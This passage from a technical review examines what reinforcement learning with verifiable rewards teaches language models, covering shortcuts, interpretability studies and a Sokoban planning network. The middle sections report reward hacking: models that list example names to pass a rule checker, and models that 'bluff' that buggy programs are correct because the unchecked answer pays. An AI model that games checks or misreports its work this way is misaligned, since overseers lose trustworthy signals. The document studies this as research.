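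In one family, called HAS, the program must accept tapes that contain a given sequence, such as green, green, red, blue, blue, and reject all others. Qwen3-4B-Instruct solved none of these problems in 128 attempts at each, so GRPO made no progress when it rewarded only fully correct programs. The researchers next gave partial credit for the share of test tapes that a program handled correctly. This reward rose for about 100 steps and then levelled off, with almost no fully correct programs. Partial credit has a weakness here, because a program that accepts every tape passes every test where accepting is correct.

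Training succeeded with a short period of partial credit followed by the stricter reward. For about 450 more steps, fewer than 1% of programs were fully correct. Success then rose suddenly, and the trained model solved all the test problems when allowed repeated attempts. Each problem specifies a different sequence, so the model must have learned a general way of building these programs, at least for sequences like those in training.

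Sun and colleagues call the sudden rise grokking, a word that usually refers to a network memorizing its training examples and only much later succeeding on new ones. Here, success on the training problems was itself near zero until the jump, so the curve doesn't show an algorithm replacing rules. One would also expect a long plateau and a steep rise if a rare method gets more reinforcement as it becomes more common, as with the shortcuts in the grammar task. The evidence for a general method is the success on new sequences, and the suddenness of the rise adds little to it.

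The recipe needed a suitable starting point. Practice on a related family of pattern-matching problems could replace the partial credit, but practice on an equally hard family of number-comparison problems could not. In PREPEND, a harder family, partial credit rose slightly, but full success stayed at zero.

To study transfer, the researchers had the same model write programs that simulate balls bouncing inside moving or rotating containers. They trained it on the basic level of six problem families, rewarding only programs that passed every test. Its success rate jumped to about 70% around step 200. The trained model scored 70–85% on basic problems, 50–75% on easy ones, 15–50% on medium ones, and less than 10% on hard ones. An exact simulator would work as well in a small container with many collisions as in a large one with few, so the decline suggests that the programs handled collisions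 accurately enough to pass the basic tests, but not exactly.

Combining skills worked much better than in OMEGA. On problems that joined two separately trained features, such as a moving container and gravity, the model's score rose from near zero to 60–70%. Sun and colleagues suggest that code is easier to combine because a program can include one module for each feature, whereas the combined mathematics problems required a new line of reasoning. The string functions in the earlier experiments also combined in this simple way.

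Success stayed near zero when the starting conditions made the ball repeat the same path forever. Sun and colleagues think such problems require a new kind of solution, as fifth-degree polynomials do. They may be right, but a ball that bounces straight up and down obeys the same laws as any other, so an exact simulator could compute its path without a new method.

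## Scheduling, subsequences and rule-finding: right answers by the wrong route

Accuracy on greatest common divisors did not show whether OMEGA's models used Euclid's method. *Limits of Generalization in RLVR* (Alam and Rastogi, 2025) uses two tasks that reveal more about the model's method, because the model has to give both a number and the list of items the number is based on.

### Two tasks with known algorithms

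In activity scheduling, the model gets a table of start and finish times and looks for the largest set of activities that do not overlap. The standard algorithm sorts the activities by finish time and goes down the list, taking each one that starts after the last chosen one has finished. Choosing the earliest finisher never hurts, because it leaves the most time for the rest. On one of the researchers' examples it works like this:

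| Activity | Start | Finish | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 04:48 | 06:14 | Take |
| 1 | 06:09 | 07:24 | Skip (overlaps with 5) |
| 2 | 07:13 | 08:23 | Take |
| 3 | 07:29 | 09:28 | Skip (overlaps with 2) |
| 4 | 08:24 | 10:18 | Take |

The right number is 3 and the right list is 5, 2, 4.

The other task is to find the longest increasing subsequence, the longest selection of values that rises from left to right. Dynamic programming stores, for each value, the length of the longest rising selection that ends there. This is one more than the largest length stored for any earlier, smaller value. In the list 797, 476, 335, 452, 606, the first three values each get 1, 452 gets 2 because it can follow 335, and 606 gets 3 because it can follow 452. Tracing back from 606 gives the answer 335, 452, 606.

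Alam and Rastogi used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on tables of 5 to 16 rows and kept some table lengths for testing only. Every problem had exactly one best list. In the main runs, the model received a reward of 1 for the right number, whatever list it gave. The number is at most 16, but a table of 16 rows allows 65,535 selections, so a right list is much stronger evidence of a working method than a right number.

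With 256 attempts per scheduling problem, the model found the exact list at least once on 64% of problems, up from 14%. Its most common list was right on 34% of problems, up from 0.4%.

On subsequences, the model stopped reasoning after a few updates and wrote only a final answer. Its most common answer for the length was right more often than the base model's, but the subsequences it listed were still poor. One reason may be that a rough estimate of the length is often right. Five different values in random order have a longest increasing subsequence of exactly 3 in 61 of the 120 possible orders, so always answering 3 would be right about half the time. These odds change if only problems with a single longest increasing subsequence are kept. As in arithmetic, reward would favour such estimates over less reliable written working.

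A small bonus for showing reasoning kept the responses long. Nearly all of them contained Python code, compared with 35% for the base model, but the model did not work through the code to get its answer. Accuracy ended up about the same as without the bonus.

This also happens on tasks other than subsequences. Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, trained a 3B Qwen model on 40 kinds of puzzle. They cut off its reasoning at successive points, forced it to answer, and measured how much the probability of its final answer changed. On 19 of the 40, the reasoning affected the answer less after training than before. When the reasoning ended up both unimportant to the answer and too vague for another model to follow, training the model to answer directly worked about as well. But on eight such puzzles, training the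 model to imitate 64 or more worked solutions before reinforcement learning restored the reasoning's effect on the answer and raised final accuracy from about 30% to between 50% and 63%. Reinforcement learning alone had therefore moved the model away from a better method that it could not yet carry out.

### A sorted list that is almost never sorted

The trained models could solve scheduling problems without correctly doing the sort that the standard algorithm starts with. Their responses often began with a list labelled as sorted by finish time. Alam and Rastogi checked these lists in models trained on stricter rewards, which either credited only the exact selection or gave partial credit for a correct beginning. With the exact-selection reward, the model's most common selection was right on 72% of problems, but its "sorted" list was exactly right only 2% of the time.

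The researchers conclude that the sorting step does not reliably drive the schedule. That seems right, but the model may still have the greedy method, which works despite many sorting errors. If the model sorts the example above wrongly as 5, 2, 1, 4, 3, going down the list still selects 5, 2 and 4. A model could also skip sorting and repeatedly look for the activity that finishes first among those that start late enough, which is a general algorithm too. Reordering the written list so that the selection ought to change would show whether the model uses that list.

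Rewarding only the sort reduced accuracy to nearly zero, because the model gave the complete sorted list as its final answer. This reward did not depend on the schedule, so the drop is weak evidence about whether sorting is a useful skill. Rewarding the sort, the selection and the number together gave more informative results, because it restored accuracy without improving the sorting on test problems. After 10 updates on sorting alone, the model recovered when the researchers switched to rewarding the right number, but after 30 it made no progress even on the training problems.

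### What a regression can and cannot show

Alam and Rastogi tried to identify the shortcut used for subsequences. They computed simple features of each list of values, such as its length, its range and its longest unbroken rise, and trained a random forest (an average of many decision trees) to predict the number the model would give. They measured the fit by R², which is 1 for perfect prediction and 0 for predictions no better than always guessing the average answer.

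| Training reward | R² | Average error of prediction |
|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | −0.002 | 2.75 |
| Right number | 0.741 | 0.27 |
| Exact list | 0.781 | 0.29 |
| Partial credit for the start of the list | 0.841 | 0.23 |
| Right number, plus format bonus | 0.867 | 0.21 |

The researchers interpret the high values as a sign that training amplified heuristics. But some of the features come very close to the true solution. One is the length found by a search that keeps only the two or three best partial subsequences, which should seldom be far off for 16 values or fewer. Others describe the list that patience sorting, an exact algorithm for this problem, builds as it runs. The researchers left out the list's length, which is the answer, but they included its average, spread and slope, from which a forest could recover much of the length. A model that solved every problem might therefore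 be just as predictable.

The table gives a reason for doubt. With rewards for exact lists, the share of problems on which the most common list was right increased from about 8% to 42%, yet R² rose slightly instead of falling. The base model's score isn't a useful comparison either, because its answers to the same problem vary a good deal between attempts, and no regression on the problem's features can predict that variation.

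The missing control is to train the same forest, on the same features, to predict the true length. If it does about as well, the R² values are not evidence of a shortcut. A sharper test would use problems on which the shortcuts give wrong answers. In the order 797, 476, 335, 452, 606, the longest unbroken rise has three values, which is also the right answer. Moving 797 to the middle gives 476, 335, 797, 452, 606, where the longest unbroken rise has only two values but the right answer is still 3. A model that consistently answered 2 to problems like this would be measuring unbroken rises.

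The answers give better evidence of a shortcut. When the model was rewarded only for the number, its most common number was right on 58% of the problems, but its most common list was right on about 8%. A model that used dynamic programming should not show such a gap, because the method yields the list with little extra work once it has the number.

### Listing the examples instead of finding the rule

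In the subsequence task, the checker was exact, but the model reached the number by a poor route. A checker can also accept answers that don't do what the task asks. In *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026) gave models descriptions of eastbound and westbound trains and asked for a logical rule that separates them. If train0 has a red car and goes east, while train1 has a blue car and goes west, one such rule is "a train goes east if it has a red car". But a model can also write only that train0 goes east. If the checker only tests whether the rule labels the given trains correctly, both answers pass.

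To tell them apart, the researchers renamed the trains and cars, left their colours and other properties alone, and checked the same answer again. A rule about red cars still works, but a list of names fails. They counted a shortcut whenever an answer passed the original check and failed the renamed one. The benchmark has 250 tasks at each of four levels:

| Model | Accuracy on hard tasks | Shortcuts: basic | Easy | Medium | Hard |
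|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 50% | 0 | 0 | 3 | 1 |
| GPT-5 mini, high effort | 44% | 0 | 1 | 23 | 59 |
| GPT-5 mini, medium effort | 23% | 0 | 0 | 14 | 18 |
| GPT-5 mini, low effort | 8% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5 nano | 3% | 0 | 37 | 147 | 184 |
| Olmo-3.1 32B | 2% | 2 | 1 | 3 | 7 |
| Olmo-3 32B | 2% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4o | 1% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

None of the eight models that the researchers class as not trained with verifiable rewards, including GPT-4o, produced shortcuts. This classification is an assumption for OpenAI's models, since the company has not published their training details. On the hard tasks, GPT-5 mini produced 59 more shortcuts at high reasoning effort than at low effort, but also about 90 more correct rules.

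Some answers presented the list as a rule. GPT-5 once wrote that a train goes east if it has one of a series of named cars, from car0_1 to car10_1. Helff and colleagues see this as a possible sign that training rewards concealment. A simpler explanation is that the task asked for a rule, so GPT-5 put the list in that form.

Longer reinforcement learning may lead to more shortcuts. Olmo-3.1, which had the same setup as Olmo-3 but more reinforcement learning, produced 13 shortcuts where Olmo-3 produced none. Thirteen in a thousand is not many, though, and Olmo-3.1 also did worse on the basic tasks (81% against 99%), so the shortcuts were not the only change.

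A controlled experiment provides much stronger causal evidence. The researchers trained two copies of a 7B Olmo model for about 500 steps, rewarding one with the original check and the other with the renamed check. In the copy rewarded with the original check, scores under both checks rose together until about step 250. Then the score under the original check kept rising while the score under the renamed check levelled off, and by the end they were about 3.5 points apart on a ten-point scale. No gap appeared in the copy rewarded with the renamed check.

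Renaming the trains does not catch every list, though. A model could describe each eastbound train by its full set of cars and colours instead of its name, which would pass both checks without capturing any pattern. Testing the rule on new trains would catch this.

Listing the eastbound trains is an unusual shortcut because it is a general algorithm for passing the original check, and works for any number of trains and any hidden rule. But it doesn't solve the problem the researchers had in mind. Whether a model has learned something general therefore depends on which task we mean, and training only enforces the one the checker defines.

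### When the shortcut pays better

Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, give a simple condition for when a shortcut wins. In one of their tasks, a model says whether a computer program is correct. It can answer "correct", which the reward pays without checking, or it can answer "buggy" and supply an input on which the program fails. On a buggy program, the unchecked answer always earns b. The honest answer earns r if the input works, which happens with probability p. To a first approximation, GRPO reinforces the shortcut when

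b > p × r

One of their models found a working input 73.5% of the time, so with r set to 1, the shortcut earns more reward once b exceeds 0.735. Across seven conditions, no run with p × r above b ended in bluffing. Some runs slightly below that threshold also avoided bluffing, because training raised p quickly enough to overtake b. When the researchers instead rewarded honest answers at random, at the model's starting success rate, getting better brought no extra reward, and every run below the threshold ended in bluffing. When the reward for honesty was too high, with p × r at three times b, two models called about half of the correct programs buggy.

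The same comparison helps explain the train results. Under the original check, a list of names always earns full reward, while an attempt at a rule earns it only if the rule is right. Listing therefore earns more reward on average on any task that the model doesn't solve every time, and the difference is largest on the hardest tasks, where most of the shortcuts occur. This doesn't explain why Olmo-3 never made lists. The model may have tried them too rarely during training for reward to strengthen them.

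A small set of possible answers raises the shortcut's success rate even when the checker is exact. For multiple-choice questions with n options, Guo, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Multiple-Choice Questions for RLVR*, write the chance that flawed reasoning still gives the right answer as

(1 − λ)s + λ/n

Here λ is the weight of random guessing, and s is how strongly flawed reasoning favours the right option, for instance because the others are obviously wrong. If λ is 0.5 and s is 0.6, going from four options to ten lowers the chance from 42.5% to 35%. Keeping four options but making the wrong ones tempting enough to bring s down to 0.2 lowers the chance to 22.5%.

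Their experiments support the view that tempting wrong answers matter. They trained Qwen2-7B on questions with two options and tested it on questions with ten. It scored 39.9% when the wrong option in training was the least tempting one available and 47.0% when it was the most tempting. Adding options helped less consistently, and models did best when training and test questions had the same number of options. Some developers, including the teams behind Kimi k1.5 and Seed-Thinking-v1.5, avoid the problem by dropping multiple-choice questions or rewriting them as open ones. Alam and Rastogi's reward for exact lists similarly replaced a question that has at most 16 possible answers with one that has thousands, and exact lists improved on both of their tasks.

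The harm an imperfect checker does depends on which wrong answers it accepts. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) trained models to add and subtract decimals, with deliberate errors in the reward. Random errors only slowed learning. But when the checker accepted any answer close enough to the right one, by about step 50 it was accepting nearly every wrong answer the model gave. The reward then barely favoured exact arithmetic over estimating, and accuracy levelled off. Accepting near misses on only one side of the right answer let through fewer errors at the start but gave worse results, apparently because it trained the model to overestimate or underestimate.

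Real checkers may do less damage. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) trained small models to write programs, using either a standard set of about three tests per problem or a set of about 105. The smaller set regularly rewarded wrong programs. After 400 training steps, the model trained on it scored only 0.2 percentage points lower on new problems than the model trained on the larger set, and the rate of rewarded wrong programs had not grown. The base models already wrote the same faulty programs. The results may differ from those with the trains because a wrong program that happens to pass three tests helps on only one problem, whereas listing names works on every train problem. Zhang's models had at most 1.5 billion parameters, and models that are larger or trained for longer might still learn a trick that works more widely.

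Developers cannot count on detecting such a trick from the training run. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) prove in *Verifier Errors in RLVR* that the complete record of prompts, answers and rewards looks the same whether all the accepted answers are correct or some are wrong. Telling the two cases apart requires information from outside the checker, such as an audit of some accepted answers or Helff and colleagues' renaming test.

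The remaining term in the comparison is p, the model's success rate with the proper method. In *When Is Compositional Reasoning Learnable from Verifiable Rewards?*, Barzilai, Wolf and Basri (2026) prove that if the base model is poor enough, training can settle on the wrong sequence of steps even for a very simple task, because the right steps too rarely lead to a right answer.

A model may also fail to learn from problems it occasionally answers correctly. Chen, He and Zhao (2026), in *The Unlearnability Phenomenon in RLVR for Language Models*, looked at mathematics problems that a model at first solved less than 10% of the time. For Qwen2.5-0.5B, 30% of these problems were still below that rate at the end of training, although the model had produced some correct answers to each. The reasoning behind those answers was often incoherent or wrong. Giving every problem the same number of correct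 answers in each batch did not close the gap between these problems and the rest, and neither did fine-tuning on correct solutions from another model.

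## What changes inside a language model when right answers are rewarded

Several groups have examined the network itself to find out which method training has strengthened, because the prompts, answers and rewards don't show this. They read its activations, switched off parts of it, or compared its weights with those of the base model.

### A check inside a Countdown model

In *The Geometry of Self-Verification in a Task-Specific Reasoning Model*, Lee, Sun and colleagues (2025) studied the step in Countdown where a model decides whether an expression equals the target. They trained Qwen2.5-3B on puzzles with three or four numbers, rewarding the right answer and the right format. The trained model wrote in a nearly fixed form. Given the numbers 20, 14 and 40 and the target 28, it listed attempts, each with a verdict such as "(not 28)", until it reached 40 × 14 / 20 and wrote "(this works)".

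This regularity let the researchers examine the network just before each verdict. They trained a probe at every layer to detect whether the model had found a solution, and its accuracy usually stayed above 90% after the first few layers. Adding the probe's direction to the activations could make the model report a solution it had not found or reject one it had, so the direction influences the verdict.

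They then looked for the parts that produce this signal. Some components in the later feed-forward layers promote words such as "success", but switching these off only made the model less certain. Attention heads mattered more. When the model had just written a correct solution, 33 of its 576 heads gave at least 10% of their attention to the target number in the prompt. On 300 puzzles the model had originally solved, switching off these heads almost always stopped it from recognizing the solution. Switching off three of them, all in layer 17, had the same effect. The model labelled correct attempts as failures and kept trying indefinitely.

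Comparing a value with a target is a general operation, but it checks less than the term "self-verification" suggests. In the example above, the model's first attempt gives 40 − 14 − 20 as −10, when it is 6. Comparing the result with the target cannot detect this error, and a wrong calculation that happened to give 28 would pass. The comparison also doesn't choose what to try next. The model goes through all four ways of adding or subtracting 14 and 20 before it tries multiplication, which looks systematic. How general this search is depends on the parts of the network that pick the next attempt, and the researchers did not look for those parts. They also do not claim to have found the whole checking circuit, since other ways of scoring the heads led to other small sets that disabled it.

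The base model already had much of this mechanism. With five worked examples in its prompt, it could solve Countdown in the same format. Disabling the 33 heads disrupted its checking too, but disabling the three heads had less effect than in the trained model. Lee and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning strengthened an existing mechanism and concentrated it in fewer heads. In a 14B model trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1, disabling 351 of 1,920 heads mostly delayed recognition of a correct solution. The model first labelled the solution as wrong and then corrected itself, so it probably has more than one way to check.

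### How many weights change

Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, compared published models before and after reinforcement learning and found that between 68.5% and 96% of the weights had not changed. For DeepSeek-R1-Zero the figure was 86%, after more than 8,000 training steps. Supervised fine-tuning left only 6–15% unchanged. The weights that did change were spread over nearly all layers. When the researchers repeated two training runs and let only those weights move, they got almost the same models, which did at least as well on tests. (Neither run used outcome reward alone. One trained on pairs of better and worse answers, and the other also scored the steps.)

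Part of this effect comes from how computers store the weights. Most developers use a 16-bit format called bfloat16, which cannot record a change smaller than about 1/256 of a weight's size, as *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (2026) explains. Reinforcement learning typically uses a learning rate of around 0.000003. If each step moved a weight of 0.5 by that much in the same direction, the stored value would take about 650 steps to change.

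*The Path Not Taken* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) used a measure that allows for this format and found that 36–92% of weights were unchanged. Most of this apparent sparsity disappeared at a higher learning rate. The location of the changes was more stable. Across five runs that trained the same 1.5B model with different data and algorithms, two runs typically shared about 58% of the weights that either had changed in the layer examined, compared with about 43% by chance. But *Sparsity Curse* (2026) found that the changes in two RL-trained models pointed in almost unrelated directions at the same layer. The base model seems to influence which weights change, but not the direction of those changes.

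Other kinds of training can also leave most of a model's weights unchanged. In experiments by Mukherjee and colleagues, rejection fine-tuning left 91.2% of the weights unchanged, while preference training on text unlike the model's own left only 7.7% unchanged. Training on answers to which a model already assigns high probability doesn't require much change to its weights.

We can't tell from these counts whether a model is using an algorithm or a collection of rules. Five per cent of a 7B model is 350 million weights, enough to hold many narrow rules. But a small change could also be enough to switch a model from guessing to a general procedure it had already learned.

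### Old steps in a new order

In *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025) tested whether a base model already has the individual steps of reasoning. Using the activations behind each sentence, they sorted trained models' sentences into 5 to 15 kinds of step, such as checking an intermediate result or backtracking. For each kind, they found a vector that pushes the base model towards that step when added to its activations. They then had the base model solve problems with the trained model running alongside. Wherever the two models predicted different next tokens, they used the trained model's activations to choose which vector to add.

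Across four RL-trained models and three sets of mathematics problems, this hybrid closed an average of 76% of the gap between the base model and the trained one. It added a vector at only about 5–12% of tokens. When the researchers chose the kind of step at random in two of the pairs, the hybrid closed only 20–28% of the gap. For models trained to imitate a stronger model's solutions, the hybrid closed an average of 11% of the gap.

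The 76% is an average over easy and hard problems. On MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems, the results for the RL-trained models were:

| Model size | Base model | Hybrid | RL-trained model | Share of gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 27.3% | 36.2% | 36.6% | 95% |
| 1.5B | 39.1% | 55.2% | 58.6% | 83% |
| 7B | 63.9% | 75.7% | 87.6% | 50% |
| 32B | 61.1% | 81.8% | 95.8% | 60% |

For the two larger models, 40–50% of the gap remains. Reward may have taught these models something that the base model lacked, or a handful of vectors may be too crude to close the gap. The hybrid also relies on more than the base model's abilities, because the trained model makes the decisions and the researchers fitted the vectors to its choice of tokens.

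Venhoff and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning mainly teaches a model when to use steps it already has. They call this knowledge "heuristics", but it need not consist of narrow rules, because much of an algorithm is the order of its steps. For example, a student who can divide but doesn't know to divide the last divisor by the remainder doesn't know Euclid's method for finding greatest common divisors. A model that learns which step comes next may be learning a general procedure made of steps it already had, or cues that happen to suit the training problems, and the hybrid model's scores are compatible with both.

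The same kind of change appears in what models write. Chen, Li and Zou (*On the Mechanism of Reasoning Pattern Selection in Reinforcement Learning*, 2025) grouped solutions by approach for simple Countdown puzzles, long sums and hard mathematics problems. Training moved the model towards the approaches that succeeded most often, while the success rate of a given approach sometimes hardly changed. The approach that training favours could still be general or narrow.

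In a small study, *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind*, Bangera and Gupta (2026) examined 13 versions of OLMo-2-1B, a one-billion-parameter model, saved during training. They inserted arithmetic errors into correct solutions to grade-school word problems and trained probes to detect the errors from the model's activations. The probes' AUROC, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, stayed between 0.80 and 0.84 in the main test, with no clear trend. Another probe distinguished early versions from late ones with an AUROC of 0.93 at the final answer, but did little better than chance at the reasoning steps.

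Bangera and Gupta conclude that training changed the model's output but not how it represents errors internally. However, accuracy rose only from 58.0% to 61.3%, so there was little improvement to explain. The first version they examined had already undergone 200 steps of reinforcement learning, so the study would miss any earlier change. A model could also learn a better order of steps without representing errors any better.

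None of these studies recovers a complete algorithm from a large RL-trained model. They identify a comparison, a set of changed weights or a repertoire of steps, any of which could be part of a general algorithm or a collection of heuristics.

### Whether the base model could already solve the problems

"Sharpening" is the idea that reward only makes a model's existing solutions more likely. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) provides the best-known evidence. Yue, Chen and colleagues gave base models and their RL-trained versions up to hundreds of attempts at each problem in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the base models overtook them as the number of attempts grew. On one set of mathematics problems, a 32B base model was about 9 points ahead at 128 attempts. In a separate run,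 average accuracy on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while the share of problems solved at least once in 256 attempts (pass@256) fell.

Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?*, explain how the curves can cross. A model that solves a problem with probability p on each attempt solves it at least once in k attempts (pass@k) with probability 1 − (1 − p)^k. Suppose a base model has a 50% chance of solving one problem and a 2% chance of solving another, and training changes these to 95% and 0.1%. Average accuracy rises from 26% to 48%, but average pass@256 falls from 99.7% to 61%. The model now solves the first problem reliably but almost never solves the second, much as training displaced a useful method on OMEGA's matrix problems.

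With many attempts, a model can also reach a right answer by luck. Answers to AIME problems are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so blind guessing would solve about 23% of them at least once in 256 attempts. Yue and colleagues therefore read the solutions to the hardest AIME problems that the base model had answered correctly. Of six clear cases, five included at least one valid solution. The sample is small, but it suggests that guessing doesn't account for most of the base model's successes.

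Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, cite studies that reached more favourable conclusions about reward after training for longer or scoring the reasoning as well as the answer. In their own experiments, ordinary reinforcement learning lowered pass@256 by an average of 0.5 points. They gained 9.8 points over the base models by finding problems at the edge of what a model could solve, showing it a few worked solutions from a teacher, and then applying GRPO. Because the teacher supplied some of the reasoning, this gain is not evidence of what reward can do alone.

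Better evidence against pure sharpening comes from controlled tasks such as symbol rewriting, where the trained model solved problems that the pretrained model never did. But a model that goes from no successes to some may still not have learned a new method. Wang and colleagues point out that if a model gets each step right 30% of the time, it completes five steps in a row only 0.24% of the time and has about a 73% chance of failing all of 128 attempts. If training on single steps raises 30% to 70%, the model completes the five steps 17% of the time. It can now solve a problem it almost never solved before, using the same procedure. Wang and colleagues trained models on single operations in invented algebraic systems and found that success on unseen problems of two to five operations closely followed the product of the success rates for the steps. However, Yuan and colleagues found with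 their text functions that improving the single steps is not always enough.

Ni, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Can GRPO Help LLMs Transcend Their Pretraining Origin?*, argue for a limit on mathematical grounds. Many training methods include a penalty for moving away from the base model. If Q is the base model's chance of answering a problem correctly and β is the strength of the penalty, the best possible trained model answers correctly with probability

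Qa / (1 − Q + Qa), where a = e^(1/β)

When β is 0.1, a is about 22,000. Training could then raise a 1% chance to 99.6%, but a one-in-a-million chance only to about 2%.

The limit is much weaker in practice. Lee and colleagues set β to 0.001, which makes a so large that the formula has little effect unless Q is extremely small, and Yue and colleagues left the penalty out of their main training runs. The formula also treats each problem separately, whereas in the chain-following task, practice on short problems helped with long ones. Pretraining still matters. Ni and colleagues trained small transformers from scratch and found that GRPO helped with unfamiliar kinds of problem only when these overlapped with the pretraining data.

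### When random rewards help

Shao and colleagues found in *Spurious Rewards* that Qwen2.5-Math-7B improved even when trained with random rewards, which correct and incorrect answers are equally likely to receive. Its accuracy on MATH-500 rose by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 for correct rewards, according to *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of faulty rewards. Llama and OLMo-2 models improved little or got worse. Qwen's gains also largely disappeared on AIME 2025, whose problems were newer than the model.

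One explanation is that the model had already seen the test problems. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B could reconstruct the rest in 54.6% of cases, compared with 3.8% for Llama3.1-8B. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) argues from the Qwen model's internals that such training activates the retrieval of stored answers. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) tested the same model on newly generated arithmetic and found steady improvement only with correct rewards. Another explanation is that GRPO's limit on the size of each update may favour habits the model already has, such as reasoning in code. A third concerns the model's general strength. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) adds that prompt formatting can substantially shift the Qwen models' starting scores, so some of a measured gain may come from learning the format.

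Memorized test problems cannot fully explain why random rewards improve accuracy. Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, found that random rewards could also improve OLMo-2 on newly generated problems, depending on how far its pretraining had progressed. In one experiment, they replaced the training questions with random tokens and kept only the instruction to solve a mathematics problem. Accuracy on real test problems rose from 20.5% to as much as 68.5%. When they removed the instruction as well, accuracy never exceeded 23%. The 68.5% is the best of 32 runs, and picking the best run requires knowing the right answers. In another experiment, average gains over 16 runs ranged from 0.6 to 13.7 points. Still, random rewards can sometimes bring out an ability the model already has, so researchers who credit correct rewards with teaching a skill should compare them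 with random rewards.

The Qwen results also may weaken the evidence for sharpening. All four RL-trained models that Venhoff and colleagues studied started from Qwen2.5 base models, and Yue and colleagues used mostly Qwen models for mathematics. If a base model has memorized part of a test, many attempts or a little steering will produce right answers it could not have worked out, and reward will seem to have added less than it did. Yue and colleagues found the same crossing of curves with a Llama model and on programming problems, so memorization is unlikely to explain all of their results. Memorization is less of a concern on newly generated tasks, including the symbol-rewriting and Manufactoria problems where the models initially scored zero.

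## Sokoban, chess and Go: planning inside the network and gaps in superhuman play

No one has recovered a complete algorithm from a large language model trained with reward, but researchers have come much closer with a small network that plays the puzzle game Sokoban. The network has about 1.3 million weights and was not pretrained, so any procedure it uses must come from its design and reinforcement learning.

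### A puzzle with moves that cannot be undone

In Sokoban, the player pushes boxes onto targets in a walled grid. The player can't pull boxes, so a box in a corner stays there and can make the level unsolvable. The levels in these studies have four boxes and an eight-by-eight playable area.

The network is a Deep Repeated ConvLSTM, or DRC, a design from 2019. Its memory has the same layout as the board, with 32 numbers for each square in each of three layers. Before every move, the network runs through its layers three times, and each run is called a tick. Each layer applies the same small filters at every square, combining information from that square and its neighbours. Training was model-free, meaning the network had no simulator of the game and no search routine to use.

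In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues, 2024), the network gains 10 for finishing a level and 1 for each box it puts on a target. It loses 1 for each box it takes off a target and 0.1 for every step. Solving a four-box level in 30 steps therefore earns 10 + 4 − 3 = 11. This is not a pure outcome reward, because the box terms give credit for partial progress and the step penalty favours short solutions, but neither specifies how to plan.

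### Reading the plan and changing it

In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) guessed that a DRC would store its plan square by square. They gave every square two labels, one for the direction from which the player would next step onto it and one for the direction in which the player would next push a box off it. Either label could be "never". Because the labels describe future moves, the researchers could fill them in only after the network had finished the level.

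They then trained probes to predict a square's labels from the network's 32 numbers for that square. These probes did far better than probes given only the board. A probe with 160 weights and input from a single square can't compute a route across the board, so the network must have already computed it.

The network formed its plan over several ticks. When the researchers made it wait five steps before acting, which gave it 15 extra ticks, the probes' predictions of its later moves kept improving. In individual levels, the predicted paths grew forward from the boxes and backward from the targets, often several at once. Sometimes a direct path appeared first, and a longer one replaced it when the direct path was blocked. The growth from both ends resembles bidirectional search, which explores from the start and the goal until the two sides meet, but the evidence for this is individual examples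 rather than a count of how often it happens.

Interventions provided stronger evidence. The researchers built levels with a short route and a long one, and the network normally took the short one. They added the probe's vector for "never" to the activations for squares on the short route, and its vector for the appropriate direction of travel to those at the start of the long route. In the last layer, this made the player take the long route in 98.8% of levels, compared with 27.8% for random changes of similar size. The corresponding intervention for boxes made the player push a box the long way round in 80.6% of levels, compared with 4.1% for random changes. In the first layer, the box intervention worked in only 56.2% of levels, compared with 31.5% for random changes.

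These were simple levels built for the purpose. On much harder ones, Taufeeque and colleagues redirected a box as intended in 49.3% of attempts. The success rate rose to 82.5% when they counted success in any of the three alternative directions and excluded pushes that would obviously trap the box. Their probe also predicted box movements 50 steps ahead with at least 90% accuracy.

Extra time improved the network's play as well as the accuracy of its plan. Six waiting steps at the start raised its success rate by 4.7%. On the levels it could solve only with this extra time, it pushed the first box onto a target about four steps too early when it didn't wait. The network had also learned to gain time by walking in circles before touching a box, even though every step reduced its reward by 0.1. About 75% of this early circling disappeared when the network was made to wait six steps first.

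### How the weights extend a path

The probes show that a plan exists but not how the network makes it. In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) traced much of the process to individual weights. They found that 59 of the network's 96 channels (32 numbers per square in each of three layers) hold parts of paths. In a "push right" channel, for example, a high value at a square means a box there will go right.

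Suppose a box is in column 3 and its target is in column 7 of the same row. The box has to be pushed right from columns 3, 4, 5 and 6. In an idealized version of the process, the network first activates "push right" at column 3, where the box starts, and at column 6, next to the target. One filter then extends the path forward from 3 to 4, and another extends it backward from 6 to 5, so the two halves meet. The forward filter in effect encodes the game's rule that a box pushed right moves one square to the right.

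Other filters let a path turn, but they are weaker, so a path tends to continue straight until something stops it. Walls produce negative values, which the same filters carry back along the path, erasing it back to an earlier junction where another direction can replace it. When two directions compete at the same square, each suppresses the other until only the stronger one remains.

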